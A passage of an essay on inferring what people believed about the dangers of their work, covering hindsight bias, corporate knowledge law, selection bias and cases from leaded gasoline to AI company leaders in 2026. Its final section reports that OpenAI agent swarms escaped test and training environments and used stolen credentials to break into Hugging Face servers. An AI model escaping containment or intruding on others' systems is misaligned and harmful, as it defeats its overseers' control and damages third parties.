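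FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat the 1975 work, with 890 participants, and two failures. *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* describes another experiment, in which people lowered their average estimate from 59% to 49% when asked to judge as if they didn't know the outcome. Some witnesses may therefore be able to set the outcome aside if an interviewer asks them to.

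Hindsight bias can distort memories of fear or confidence. Someone who worked on a project that ended badly may remember having been more worried than they were. Bethe may have remembered being surer than he was in 1942 that a bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, because none ever did. By the time Rotblat described his reasons for leaving Los Alamos, he had seen forty years of the arms race he said he had feared.

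A document from the time doesn't rely on the writer's later memory, but historians who know the outcome may still overestimate what the writer knew. Gross and Bayen (2017) point out the same risk with jurors, who may overestimate what a defendant knew beforehand.

### When a company "knows" something

American law usually holds a company responsible for what an individual employee did and thought at work. Under the collective knowledge doctrine, some courts also add together what different employees knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987), Judge Bownes upheld a bank's conviction for failing to report 31 large cash withdrawals by one customer. The trial judge had told jurors that if employee A knew one part of the reporting rules, B another and C a third, "the bank knows them all". Bownes approved the instruction, reasoning that large companies divide information among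 their staff.

In *Functional Corporate Knowledge*, the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis (2019) objects that having information is different from knowing what follows from it. A person handed $1.61, $2.37 and $0.96 does not know whether she has five dollars until she adds them up. Similarly, two tellers might each pay the same customer $5,500, while a third employee knows that the bank must report anything over $10,000. If nobody has added the two payments together, a court that says the bank knew is punishing carelessness as if it were knowledge.

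But if one person must know everything, a company can protect itself by keeping its employees from sharing what they know. Diamantis imagines a gas pipeline company in which the lawyers know the safety rules and the field staff know how the pipeline is run. An executive could stop the two departments from talking, and no individual would then know that the company was breaking the law. Diamantis proposes that courts ask how much effort it would have taken to combine the information, and whether similar companies would have managed to do so.

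His account of the bank case is a reason to check the original document. He says no employee knew all the relevant facts, but according to Bownes, the customer handed all his checks to a single teller each time, and two head tellers knew about both the withdrawals and the rules. A former teller testified that one of the head tellers, Patricia Murphy, had once deliberately not filed a report because the man was "a good customer". Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael (2026), in *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics*, conclude that the bank's conviction seems to have rested on her intent. But the jury had acquitted Murphy of the charges against her personally, and Bownes also thought it could have found the bank flagrantly indifferent to its duties.

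Support for the doctrine has since weakened. The D.C. Circuit (2010) rejected it as "a type of loose constructive knowledge" in a case about false claims by a government contractor. Nyquist and colleagues report that in December 2025 Justice Department officials told a conference that prosecutors should generally pursue a company only if they could also charge an individual. Charging an individual can be difficult even when a company admits wrongdoing. General Motors admitted hiding a fatal flaw in its ignition switches, but when critics asked why no individual faced charges, the prosecutor replied that criminal intent "can be hard to prove" (quoted in Diamantis's earlier article, *Corporate Criminal Minds*).

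Adding up what employees knew can help decide whether a company should have acted. It cannot show that anyone acted against their own belief.

Even a memo addressed to the chief executive does not prove that he received it, read it or believed it. If there is a 90% chance that it reached him, a two in three chance that he then read it, and a 50% chance that he believed what he read, the chance that the memo convinced him is only 30%.

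In the bank case, prosecutors had evidence that Murphy knew the withdrawals had to be reported. A memo about the rules had gone to all head tellers in May 1983, an auditor had discussed the duty to report with Murphy, and another teller said she had learned from Murphy that the withdrawals were reportable. A person's reply to a warning can also be evidence of what they believed. Zuckerberg's reasons for rejecting Stewart's proposal on cosmetic-surgery filters are better evidence of his beliefs than slides he may not have opened.

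### What going ahead reveals

Continuing with dangerous work can be weak evidence that a person isn't afraid of it, though people often treat it as proof. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that an executive believes her product is dangerous. Suppose also that 80% of executives who believe this would continue anyway, perhaps because of rivals or expected benefits, and that 95% of those who don't believe it would continue. If the executive continues, the observer can update the estimate with Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. It falls only from 50% to about 46%.

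Suppose 80 out of 100 people who believe the work is dangerous would carry on, along with 95 out of 100 who don't. Believers would make up 80 of those 175 people, or about 46%. If an observer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that an executive believes the work is dangerous, seeing the executive continue should therefore lower that estimate by only about four points.

Other acts would be more informative. The percentages in this table are invented, and each estimate starts from 50%:

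| What the executive does | Believers who would do it | Non-believers who would do it | New estimate that she believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continues the work | 80% | 95% | 46% |
| Gives a public warning that also advertises the product | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| Stops or delays at a large cost | 20% | 5% | 80% |
| Pays for an independent study and gives up control over its release | 30% | 3% | 91% |

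The ratio between the two middle columns matters more than the cost of the act. A safety programme that a regulator requires may be very expensive, but non-believers would have to pay for it too. A small private act can reveal more, as when a tobacco executive gives up smoking and tells his children never to start.

Not doing these things is much weaker evidence. If the executive does not pay for the independent study, the estimate falls only from 50% to 42%, since most believers wouldn't have paid for one either. The result also depends on the starting estimate, and an observer who began at 10% would reach only 53% after seeing her fund the study.

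### The evidence in each case

In the table below, "strong" means a person's own words or actions at the time show the belief. "Moderate" means there is good evidence that someone told them of the danger, or there is some support for their own later account. "Weak" means the case for the belief depends on inference or disputed testimony. The grades do not measure how dangerous the work was.

| Case | Belief in question | Best evidence | Grade |
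|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded gasoline | The makers thought the fuel was dangerous | Illness and deaths in the factories; outside warnings about exhaust, which Kehoe privately scorned | Strong for workers, weak for the public |
| Igniting the atmosphere | Project leaders saw a real chance of it in July 1945 | A novelist's account of what Compton said, which Bethe disputed | Weak |
| Scientists who left or petitioned | They feared how governments would use the bomb | The Franck Report and Szilard's petition; Rotblat's essay of 1985 | Strong for the petitioners, moderate for Rotblat |
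| Hydrogen bomb | The advisers thought it threatened mankind | The annexes they signed in October 1949 | Strong for 1949, weak for Oppenheimer in 1951 |
| Tobacco | The companies' staff and leaders thought smoking caused disease | Chemists' reports and warnings given to Cullman | Strong for several scientists, moderate for Cullman, weak for executives who left no record |
| Exxon | Its scientists and chief executives accepted the climate science | Internal reports and published papers; no private admission by Raymond | Strong for the scientists, weak for Raymond |
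| H5N1 experiments | Fouchier thought his work could plausibly start a pandemic | His public statements, which changed, and his later calculation of a negligible risk | Weak |
| Instagram | Meta's staff and executives thought the app harmed teenagers | Tests of recommendations to predatory adults; surveys and a disputed pilot study | Strong for staff on predatory adults, weak for executives on depression |

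## How the choice of cases shapes the lesson

Leaded gasoline, cigarettes and Instagram are famous because of deaths, leaks or lawsuits. Choosing cases by how they ended, known as selection on the outcome, can make it look common for people to go ahead with work that worries them when it may be rare. Even perfect evidence of what Kehoe, Cullman and Raymond believed would not show how often this happens.

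### How selection misleads

Geddes, a political scientist, used studies of economic growth to show the problem in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990). Scholars had seen that the governments of fast-growing countries such as Taiwan, South Korea and Brazil all kept tight control of workers, and concluded that this helped growth. But slow-growing countries might have done the same. Geddes scored developing countries from 1 (free unions) to 4 (banned or wholly controlled unions) and compared the scores with growth from 1960 to 1982. The scores accounted for 56% of the variation in growth among seven East Asian countries but only 7% across the developing world, where countries with tighter control grew slightly more slowly.

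Geddes also tested Theda Skocpol's theory, based mainly on France, Russia and China, that foreign military threats help to cause revolutions. She looked at Latin American countries with the kind of society the theory requires. Seven times, a country suffered a military defeat and was invaded or lost territory, but had no revolution within twenty years. Of the three revolutions that did occur, only one followed such a defeat. She acknowledged that neither test was a full disproof, but the results of both differed from what the famous cases had suggested. Explaining Exxon's or Philip Morris's conduct by the company's profits has the same problem, because companies that stopped may have had large profits too.

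An invented example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose 100 groups come to fear their own work, and 30 continue while 70 stop. Historians and journalists remember 14 of those that continued and three of those that stopped. Among the remembered groups, 82% (14 of 17) went ahead, although the true figure is 30%. Someone who knew that groups that continued were about 11 times as likely to be remembered (14 in 30 against 3 in 70) could correct the error, but nobody has that number for real history.

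The same process can make the fears look more justified than they were. If ten of the 30 groups that continued did serious harm, and people remember all ten but only four of the other 20, the fears seem justified in 71% of cases instead of 33%.

The year a story ends can also bias it. Geddes's third example was Albert Hirschman's study of inflation in Chile, which covered events only up to 1961. By then inflation had fallen to 10%, from 84% in 1955. Hirschman suggested that Chileans would learn to bring it under control, but it later rose higher than ever.

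Geddes still thought that studies of dramatic cases were good for working out how something happens and for suggesting causes. For example, the tobacco files are excellent evidence of how a company manufactures doubt, but they can't show how many companies do it.

### Biologists and recombinant DNA

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus into bacteria that live in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in rodents, and the biologist Robert Pollack called him to ask what would happen if the bacteria escaped. Berg put off that part of the experiment. In July 1974, as joining DNA from different organisms (recombinant DNA) became easier, he and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other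 would give them DNA from animal viruses.

Scientists seem to have complied. In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the work could resume if the precautions matched the estimated danger. They proposed sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. They still ruled out a few experiments. The US government issued detailed rules in 1976.

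The pause delayed most of the researchers by about seven months, though some waited longer for the rules or for suitable bacteria. They could do other work in the meantime. The feared epidemics never came, and officials relaxed the rules within a few years. James Watson came to regret signing the 1974 letter. Berg defended the pause, but wrote in 2008 that it had been easier because most of the scientists worked for public institutions and could speak freely.

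### Mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other like a pair of hands, but life mostly uses one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made entirely of the opposite forms. Adamala and Glass say in *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn* that they began working towards a mirror cell around 2018, hoping to study life with less contamination and to make longer-lasting drugs. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation gave two universities almost $4 million for such work, according to the Congressional Research Service (CRS, 2025).

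Then they learned that the feature they valued might make the bacteria deadly. Immune systems recognise many germs by the shape of their molecules, and so do the viruses that prey on bacteria. Mirror bacteria might therefore grow unchecked inside people, animals and plants, living on nutrients that have no handedness. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) recommended that nobody make them. Some of the 38 scientists had long hoped to make mirror bacteria themselves, and most had at first doubted that the danger was serious. They did not trust containment either, because somebody could fairly easily remove the safeguards from a harmless version once it existed.

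Adamala later said that virtually everyone in the small community interested in mirror cells had agreed not to make them (Slashdot, *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research*). In July 2026, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reported that no group was known to be trying to make one. The same month, *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) noted that some laboratories had stated the goal of building a mirror cell, and warned that some scientists might pursue it despite the risk. The new American policy on dangerous research denies federal money to such work, but Huxiu reported in September that no government had passed a law against it.

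The danger from mirror cells remains uncertain. At a workshop in September 2025, participants disagreed about whether the cells could survive in nature, and one said that evidence for judging the threat was lacking (National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026)). Another speaker said the biology has a selection problem, because data on how well organisms survive come from organisms that did survive.

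Stopping work toward mirror life was fairly easy because the goal was far away and there was a good substitute. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) estimates that mirror life is 10 to 30 years off, and chemists can already make mirror molecules for drugs without a mirror organism. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) identifies few benefits of mirror life beyond satisfying curiosity and technical ambition. But curiosity and technical ambition were strong motives for Oppenheimer's colleagues, so it matters that the mirror-life scientists resisted them.

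### DuPont and CFCs

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that CFCs, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, where it blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. DuPont, the largest producer, promised to stop making CFCs if credible evidence showed that they threatened health, much as Kehoe had promised for leaded gasoline.

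For more than a decade DuPont disputed the evidence. It looked for substitutes but cut back the search around 1980, when strict regulation seemed unlikely. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and in September 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to halve the use of CFCs. On 4 March 1988 DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, was still telling three senators that the scientific evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. Eleven days later a NASA-led panel reported that ozone had thinned over the heavily populated parts of the northern hemisphere too. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs.

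DuPont would look like the makers of leaded gasoline in a history that ended on 4 March, and like a model company in one that started on 24 March. The fairest description is that it kept its promise late, after others had produced the evidence.

CFCs brought in about $600 million a year for DuPont, roughly 2% of its sales, and the company expected to sell the replacements at higher prices. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in 1997 that regulation had come to suit DuPont's business strategy. The Montreal Protocol also restricted DuPont's competitors, which weakened the argument that they would keep making CFCs if DuPont stopped. Cigarette companies had no comparable product to sell instead.

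All three groups could keep most of what they wanted while giving up the dangerous part, and so could the flu researchers who paused their H5N1 experiments for a year. These examples show that worried people sometimes stop, but are poor evidence of what an organisation would do if stopping meant giving up its main business.

### Alarms that came to nothing

In 1999 newspapers reported fears that a new particle collider at Brookhaven, New York, might destroy the Earth. People worried that it might create a black hole or a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter that could convert everything it touched into more of itself. Brookhaven's director asked a group of physicists to investigate, and they found no credible danger. The collider started up in 2000. Similar fears, and a lawsuit, preceded the opening of a larger collider at CERN, near Geneva, in 2008.

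As with the fear of igniting the atmosphere, the world's survival since then is weak evidence of safety. Suppose someone thought it equally likely that a collider's chance of destroying the world each year is one in 1,000 or one in a billion. The world would have a 97.5% chance of surviving 25 years at the higher risk and an almost 100% chance at the lower one, so its survival should reduce that person's confidence in the higher risk only from 50% to about 49.4%. Also, people looking back will always find that they survived, however reckless their predecessors were, because nobody would be left to look back if a collider had destroyed the world.

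The physicists had better evidence than the Earth's survival. Cosmic rays, particles from space, have been striking planets and stars for billions of years at higher energies than any collider produces. A safety group calculated in 2008 that cosmic rays had already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 of CERN's experimental programmes on Earth. The Earth's survival has the problem just described, but we can also see that the Moon and the stars have survived. One objection was that black holes made by cosmic rays might pass straight through the Earth, whereas a collider could make slow ones that stay. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered that white dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop even the fast black holes, and have survived.

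False alarms may be less common than their reputation suggests. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner reviewed 88 supposed false alarms for the European Environment Agency in 2013 and accepted only four as cases of needless regulation, including American measures against saccharin and swine flu. In many of the others, the danger was real or scientists had not settled the question. But critics of regulation had compiled these examples, and most mistaken fears probably never led to regulation, so four in 88 is not the error rate for warnings in general.

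### Looking for a fairer sample

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has tried to correct the neglect of cases in which people held back. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for technologies that somebody could have expected to profit from but did not pursue, because of concerns about harm that would not fall directly on them. A product that a company drops for fear of bankruptcy would not qualify. The researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking people and searching the literature, then choose promising ones to study.

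AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three investigated cases: cooling the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere, nuclear power in some countries, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. CFCs are on a longer list of plausible cases that AI Impacts has not investigated. Spraying particles might prevent an estimated $1 trillion to $10 trillion of climate damage a year by the middle of the century, at a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion. Restraint was not always wise. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* estimates that blocking nuclear power has sometimes meant a country lost tens of billions of dollars and thousands of lives a year.

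Rick Korzekwa, who wrote that last piece, thinks its main weakness is that it is unclear who was tempted. Faster vaccine trials might have saved many thousands of people from Covid-19, but Pfizer would not necessarily have earned more, and a benefit spread across the whole world may not tempt anyone in particular. He also found that scientists have unusual influence early on. Research on cooling the planet was taboo until the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo, and within two years the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold.

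The collection is useful, but it selects on the outcome because it includes only technologies that somebody resisted. Adding tobacco and leaded gasoline makes the set more varied but doesn't show how common either response is. To find that out, someone would have to list warnings before knowing how they turned out, such as every hazard that scientists raised in *Science* and *Nature* in 1974, and then follow all of them. That list would include Berg's letter and Molina and Rowland's paper, along with now-forgotten fears.

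### Picking a precedent

People arguing about a decision rarely sample history this way. In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong studied how President Johnson's advisers decided in 1965 to send large numbers of American troops to Vietnam. Many compared Vietnam with Korea, where American intervention had saved the South. George Ball, a senior diplomat who opposed the plan, compared it instead with the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu in 1954. He also listed ways South Vietnam differed from South Korea, but persuaded few of his colleagues.

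Khong argued that the analogies shaped what officials thought was at stake and how likely they were to win, and that each side was not just choosing a war that suited its position. He also argued that people tend to choose a precedent for its superficial similarity and keep it when the evidence turns against it. A bad precedent can therefore mislead someone who uses it sincerely.

Matthijs Maas's 2023 literature review, *AI Is Like…*, lists 55 analogies for AI, including a tool, an alien and a weapon. The choice of analogy affects policy, since people who think of AI as a tool will probably want product safety rules, while those who think of it as a weapon may want arms control.

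People also choose selectively among precedents for stopping. In March 2023 an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems said that society had paused other dangerous technologies, citing human cloning, changes to inherited human genes, gain-of-function research and eugenics, but it did not mention the hydrogen bomb. That October the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who wants AI built faster, published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. It presents the restriction of nuclear power as a catastrophic mistake but leaves out leaded gasoline, where the mistake was to wait for proof of harm before restricting it.

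Even a single case can be an example of stopping at one time and of going ahead at another. When the open letter cited gain-of-function research in 2023, the American pause on funding it had ended five years earlier, and the next one was two years away.

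## What AI company leaders have said and done

The heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have themselves described the dangers of AI, in some cases before they had a company, and have gone on building it. Tobacco and oil executives, by contrast, disputed dangers that their own scientists had described. The AI leaders' public statements are easy to date and quote, but their private papers are scarcer, and many of those that have become public come from a single lawsuit over OpenAI.

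### Early warnings

Shane Legg wrote about the dangers of superintelligent machines in his 2008 doctoral thesis, two years before he co-founded DeepMind. In June 2011 he told an interviewer that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century". His co-founder Demis Hassabis said less in public, but when Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the founders insisted on an ethics board and a ban on military use.

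On 27 October 2013, Dario Amodei debated how to deal with the risk from superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to argue that superintelligence might destroy humanity. Amodei was not working in technology at the time. In 2017, when he worked at OpenAI, he said on a podcast that its technical safety team consisted of himself and one colleague. He feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety, and hoped they could learn to cooperate.

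Elon Musk said in October 2014 that with AI "we are summoning the demon". Sam Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

Neither Altman nor Amodei had an AI company to promote yet. Legg did, so his 2011 remark is slightly weaker evidence that he was sincere. All of them were relying on arguments about machines that nobody had built, so they could measure little.

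### Why they founded companies

On 25 May 2015 Altman emailed Musk about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If AI was going to be developed anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether his firm should start "a Manhattan Project for AI". That December the two men and several others launched OpenAI as a non-profit.

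The email shows that Altman believed the race argument before he had a large company to defend. But he did not estimate how Google would respond to a new competitor.

Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. In his November 2026 essay, Amodei says he thought a careful company could reduce the total risk from AI, because competitors would copy its safety practices to attract staff and customers. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then take much more interest in that practice. He admits that this approach works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

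Musk signed the March 2023 pause letter, but he had registered xAI earlier that month. He argued that a "maximally curious" AI would be safe because it would find humanity interesting. Each founder could believe that one more careful company would help, but the result was three new competitors for DeepMind.

### The extinction statement and the numbers

On 30 May 2023 Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Legg signed a one-sentence statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research group. It said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Musk did not sign it.

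Altman had been vaguer two weeks earlier, when he testified to a Senate subcommittee. Senator Richard Blumenthal read out Altman's 2015 sentence about the continued existence of humanity and suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs. Altman talked about jobs in reply. When another witness pointed out that he had not named his worst fear, he said it was that the industry would cause "significant harm to the world", which was true but less specific than his earlier writing.

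Some of the leaders have given probabilities, while others have avoided them:

| Leader | Date | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| Legg | June 2011 | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", for human extinction soon after human-level AI |
| Altman | January 2023 | The bad case is "lights out for all of us" |
| Amodei | October 2023 | "Somewhere between 10 and 25%", for a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation |
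| Musk | March 2024 | "About 10% or 20% or something like that", for AI ending humanity |
| Hassabis | July 2025 | "Definitely non-zero" and "probably non-negligible" |
| Amodei | September 2025 | A "25% chance that things go really, really badly" |

These answers measure different things. Amodei's figures include disasters that people cause by misusing AI, and a civilisation could suffer a catastrophe without dying out. Hassabis said he avoided giving a number because it would imply a precision that nobody has.

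Amodei's 25% risk estimate is also compatible with his 2026 statement that the right choices can make the risks very small, if he thinks the wrong choices are likely. For example, if the risk is 2% when companies and governments choose well and 40% when they choose badly, an overall risk of 25% implies about a 60% chance that they will choose badly.

Amodei's warnings became longer and more specific in 2026. In January, he published a 20,000-word essay on how AI "will test" humanity (Kahn, 2026). In September, he wrote that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet.

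### Releases and broken promises

Anthropic finished training its first Claude model in the summer of 2022 but did not release it then, partly because it feared speeding up a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Anthropic followed with Claude in March 2023, xAI with Grok that November and Google with Gemini that December. All four companies have kept releasing stronger models since.

AI company leaders have also weakened or missed some of their commitments. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power over four years to a team working on how to control superintelligence. It disbanded the team within a year, and Fortune reported that the team had never received that share. In February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to use AI for weapons. Hassabis, who had made a ban on military use a condition of selling DeepMind, co-wrote the post announcing the change. xAI released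 Grok 4 in July 2025 without the usual safety report and published one the next month.

In 2023, Anthropic promised not to train more dangerous models until it had adequate safeguards for them. Time reported in February 2026 that the company had dropped this promise because its leaders did not think it would help to stop while competitors went ahead. AI company leaders had earlier started their companies because of the same race argument.

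### The calls to slow down in 2026

In July OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Nobody was hurt, but the leaders could now cite an actual event as well as arguments.

Later that month, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that each company was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. The signatories included senior staff such as Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic.

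Amodei went further on 12 September, writing that companies must improve their models more slowly, though he did not propose that they stop training them. He wanted them to slow down because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and because the Hugging Face attack showed how a more capable swarm might behave. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the danger from them, but he argued that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

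*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei's rivals agreed with his essay within hours. Musk wrote that "Dario is right", Altman agreed "that we need to pace the frontier", and Hassabis said the essay "points towards the right path forward". David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they didn't, people would know the call to slow down was a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that favour the companies they are supposed to control.

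OpenAI and Anthropic did some of this. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after another agent escaped from a training environment. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants* (Constantin, 2026) reports that around the start of October the company shelved the launch of its Astra model, which had failed OpenAI's own safety tests. A safety policy should stop the launch of a product that fails its tests, though many companies have not met that standard.

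Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei explaining that the company wanted better alignment and security for the model than it had at the time. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

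Lifland reports that in a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, although he thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is so small because Anthropic's other research continues. Anthropic also said it would try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. The group estimates that if Anthropic kept this up, AI would take over AI research about two weeks later than otherwise, and nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later.

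The delay may therefore hurt Anthropic a lot and still hardly change when dangerous AI arrives. It is better evidence of Amodei's worry than of any gain in safety. But the forecast covers only timing, and Anthropic said it aimed to use the six weeks for security and alignment work, which could be useful even if dangerous AI arrives no later.

On 30 November, in the OpenAI post *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. A company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. They wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its future, but they also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".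 Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

Hassabis and Musk had endorsed Amodei's call, which cost them much less than a delay would have.

### Resignations and dismissals

Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 50%. But he said Google had acted very responsibly, so his departure is not evidence of misconduct there.

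Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, though Alexander reports that this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Kokotajlo thinks there is about an 80% chance that AI kills everyone. In 2026 The Verge quoted an unnamed former xAI employee who called safety "a dead org" at the company. This employee is a much weaker source than Kokotajlo, who spoke under his own name and risked money.

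Jacob Coxon, who had worked on pretraining at Anthropic and OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. In his resignation thread, he gave a different explanation for each company of the gap between what people there believed about AI's dangers and what they did. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". People at Anthropic, in his account, understood the stakes but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to build AI themselves. He called this a "hubristic gamble" and said that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models.

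Anthropic's leaders mostly did not dispute Coxon's description of the danger. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science work, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (reported in Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Amodei said, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him" (quoted in paddo, 2026, *I Agree With Jacob*). They disagreed with Coxon mainly about what to do, since Amodei still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable.

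David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, announced his departure in The Atlantic in early October. He wrote that the company had "thrived by trial and error" and was not taking enough care as it rushed from one launch to the next. He wanted AI companies to copy nuclear power plants, where layers of backup keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security, working more with outside testers and making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

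In the same week, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) says they were accused of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. The three published a letter on 8 October denying that they had mishandled anything. They worried that the company's messages about the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly about safety.

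Korbak said his managers had objected to how he communicated with METR, a non-profit that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to make sure AI systems can still be monitored. According to the letter, he had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety above its near-term interests.

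OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), the company gave no further details. Both accounts could be partly true, because someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work. The messages to METR would help settle the question, but outsiders would also need to know whether OpenAI enforced the same rule against staff who shared information for other reasons.

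### What the private papers show

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, and both sides released old emails. One exchange shows that fear of unsafe AI led OpenAI's founders to plan for less openness than they described in public. At its launch in December 2015, OpenAI said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish their work. Less than a month later, its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, wrote to Musk, Altman and Brockman that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He worried that somebody unscrupulous might use published research to build an unsafe system. Musk answered, "Yup."

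In September 2017 Brockman and Sutskever wrote to Musk that they shared his worry that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", and that they also feared Musk might end up with absolute control. In a private journal from that year, which also became public through the lawsuit, Brockman asked himself what would take him to $1 billion. The entry fits Page Hedley's account of him and is good evidence of a financial motive, but it does not show that Brockman thought the danger was invented.

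Altman said in May 2024 that he had not known OpenAI could threaten to take back the shares of departing staff who refused to sign agreements like Kokotajlo's. Vox then published company documents that gave OpenAI this power and had his signature on them. He may have signed without reading closely, but the documents make his denial harder to believe. They also show why former employees' silence about OpenAI was poor evidence that they had no complaints.

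In March 2023 Anthropic said publicly that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities, but a month later TechCrunch reported on a pitch to investors in which the company planned a model ten times as capable as the strongest then available. The pitch also predicted that the companies leading in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch. In a 2025 message to staff, published by Wired, Amodei defended seeking money from Gulf states, writing that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on.

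None of these papers shows a leader privately dismissing a danger he warned about in public. Altman's email to Musk matches what he had published three months earlier, and Coxon says executives are more frightened in private than they admit. But the most revealing emails date from 2015 to 2017, when the writers had no powerful AI and little revenue to lose. Far fewer internal papers from Google DeepMind and xAI are public, so Hassabis's private views in particular are hard to check.

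## Where the comparison with AI leaders holds and where it fails

In November 2025 Dario Amodei said on the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that he talks so much about the dangers of AI because AI companies that kept quiet could end up like cigarette or opioid companies, which knew of dangers but did not talk about them and certainly did not prevent them. In CBS News' *This is an industry that's out of control*, a whistleblower from the US Drug Enforcement Administration said opioid distributors knew they were fuelling an epidemic when they shipped large quantities of the drugs to rogue pharmacies. By talking about dangers, an AI company can avoid the first fault Amodei described, silence, but not the second, failing to prevent harm.

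When signing *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026, OpenAI research scientist Alex Zhao wrote that people on the Manhattan Project had thought their test might ignite the oxygen in the atmosphere and had gone ahead with it anyway. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported the comparison as a warning that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks.

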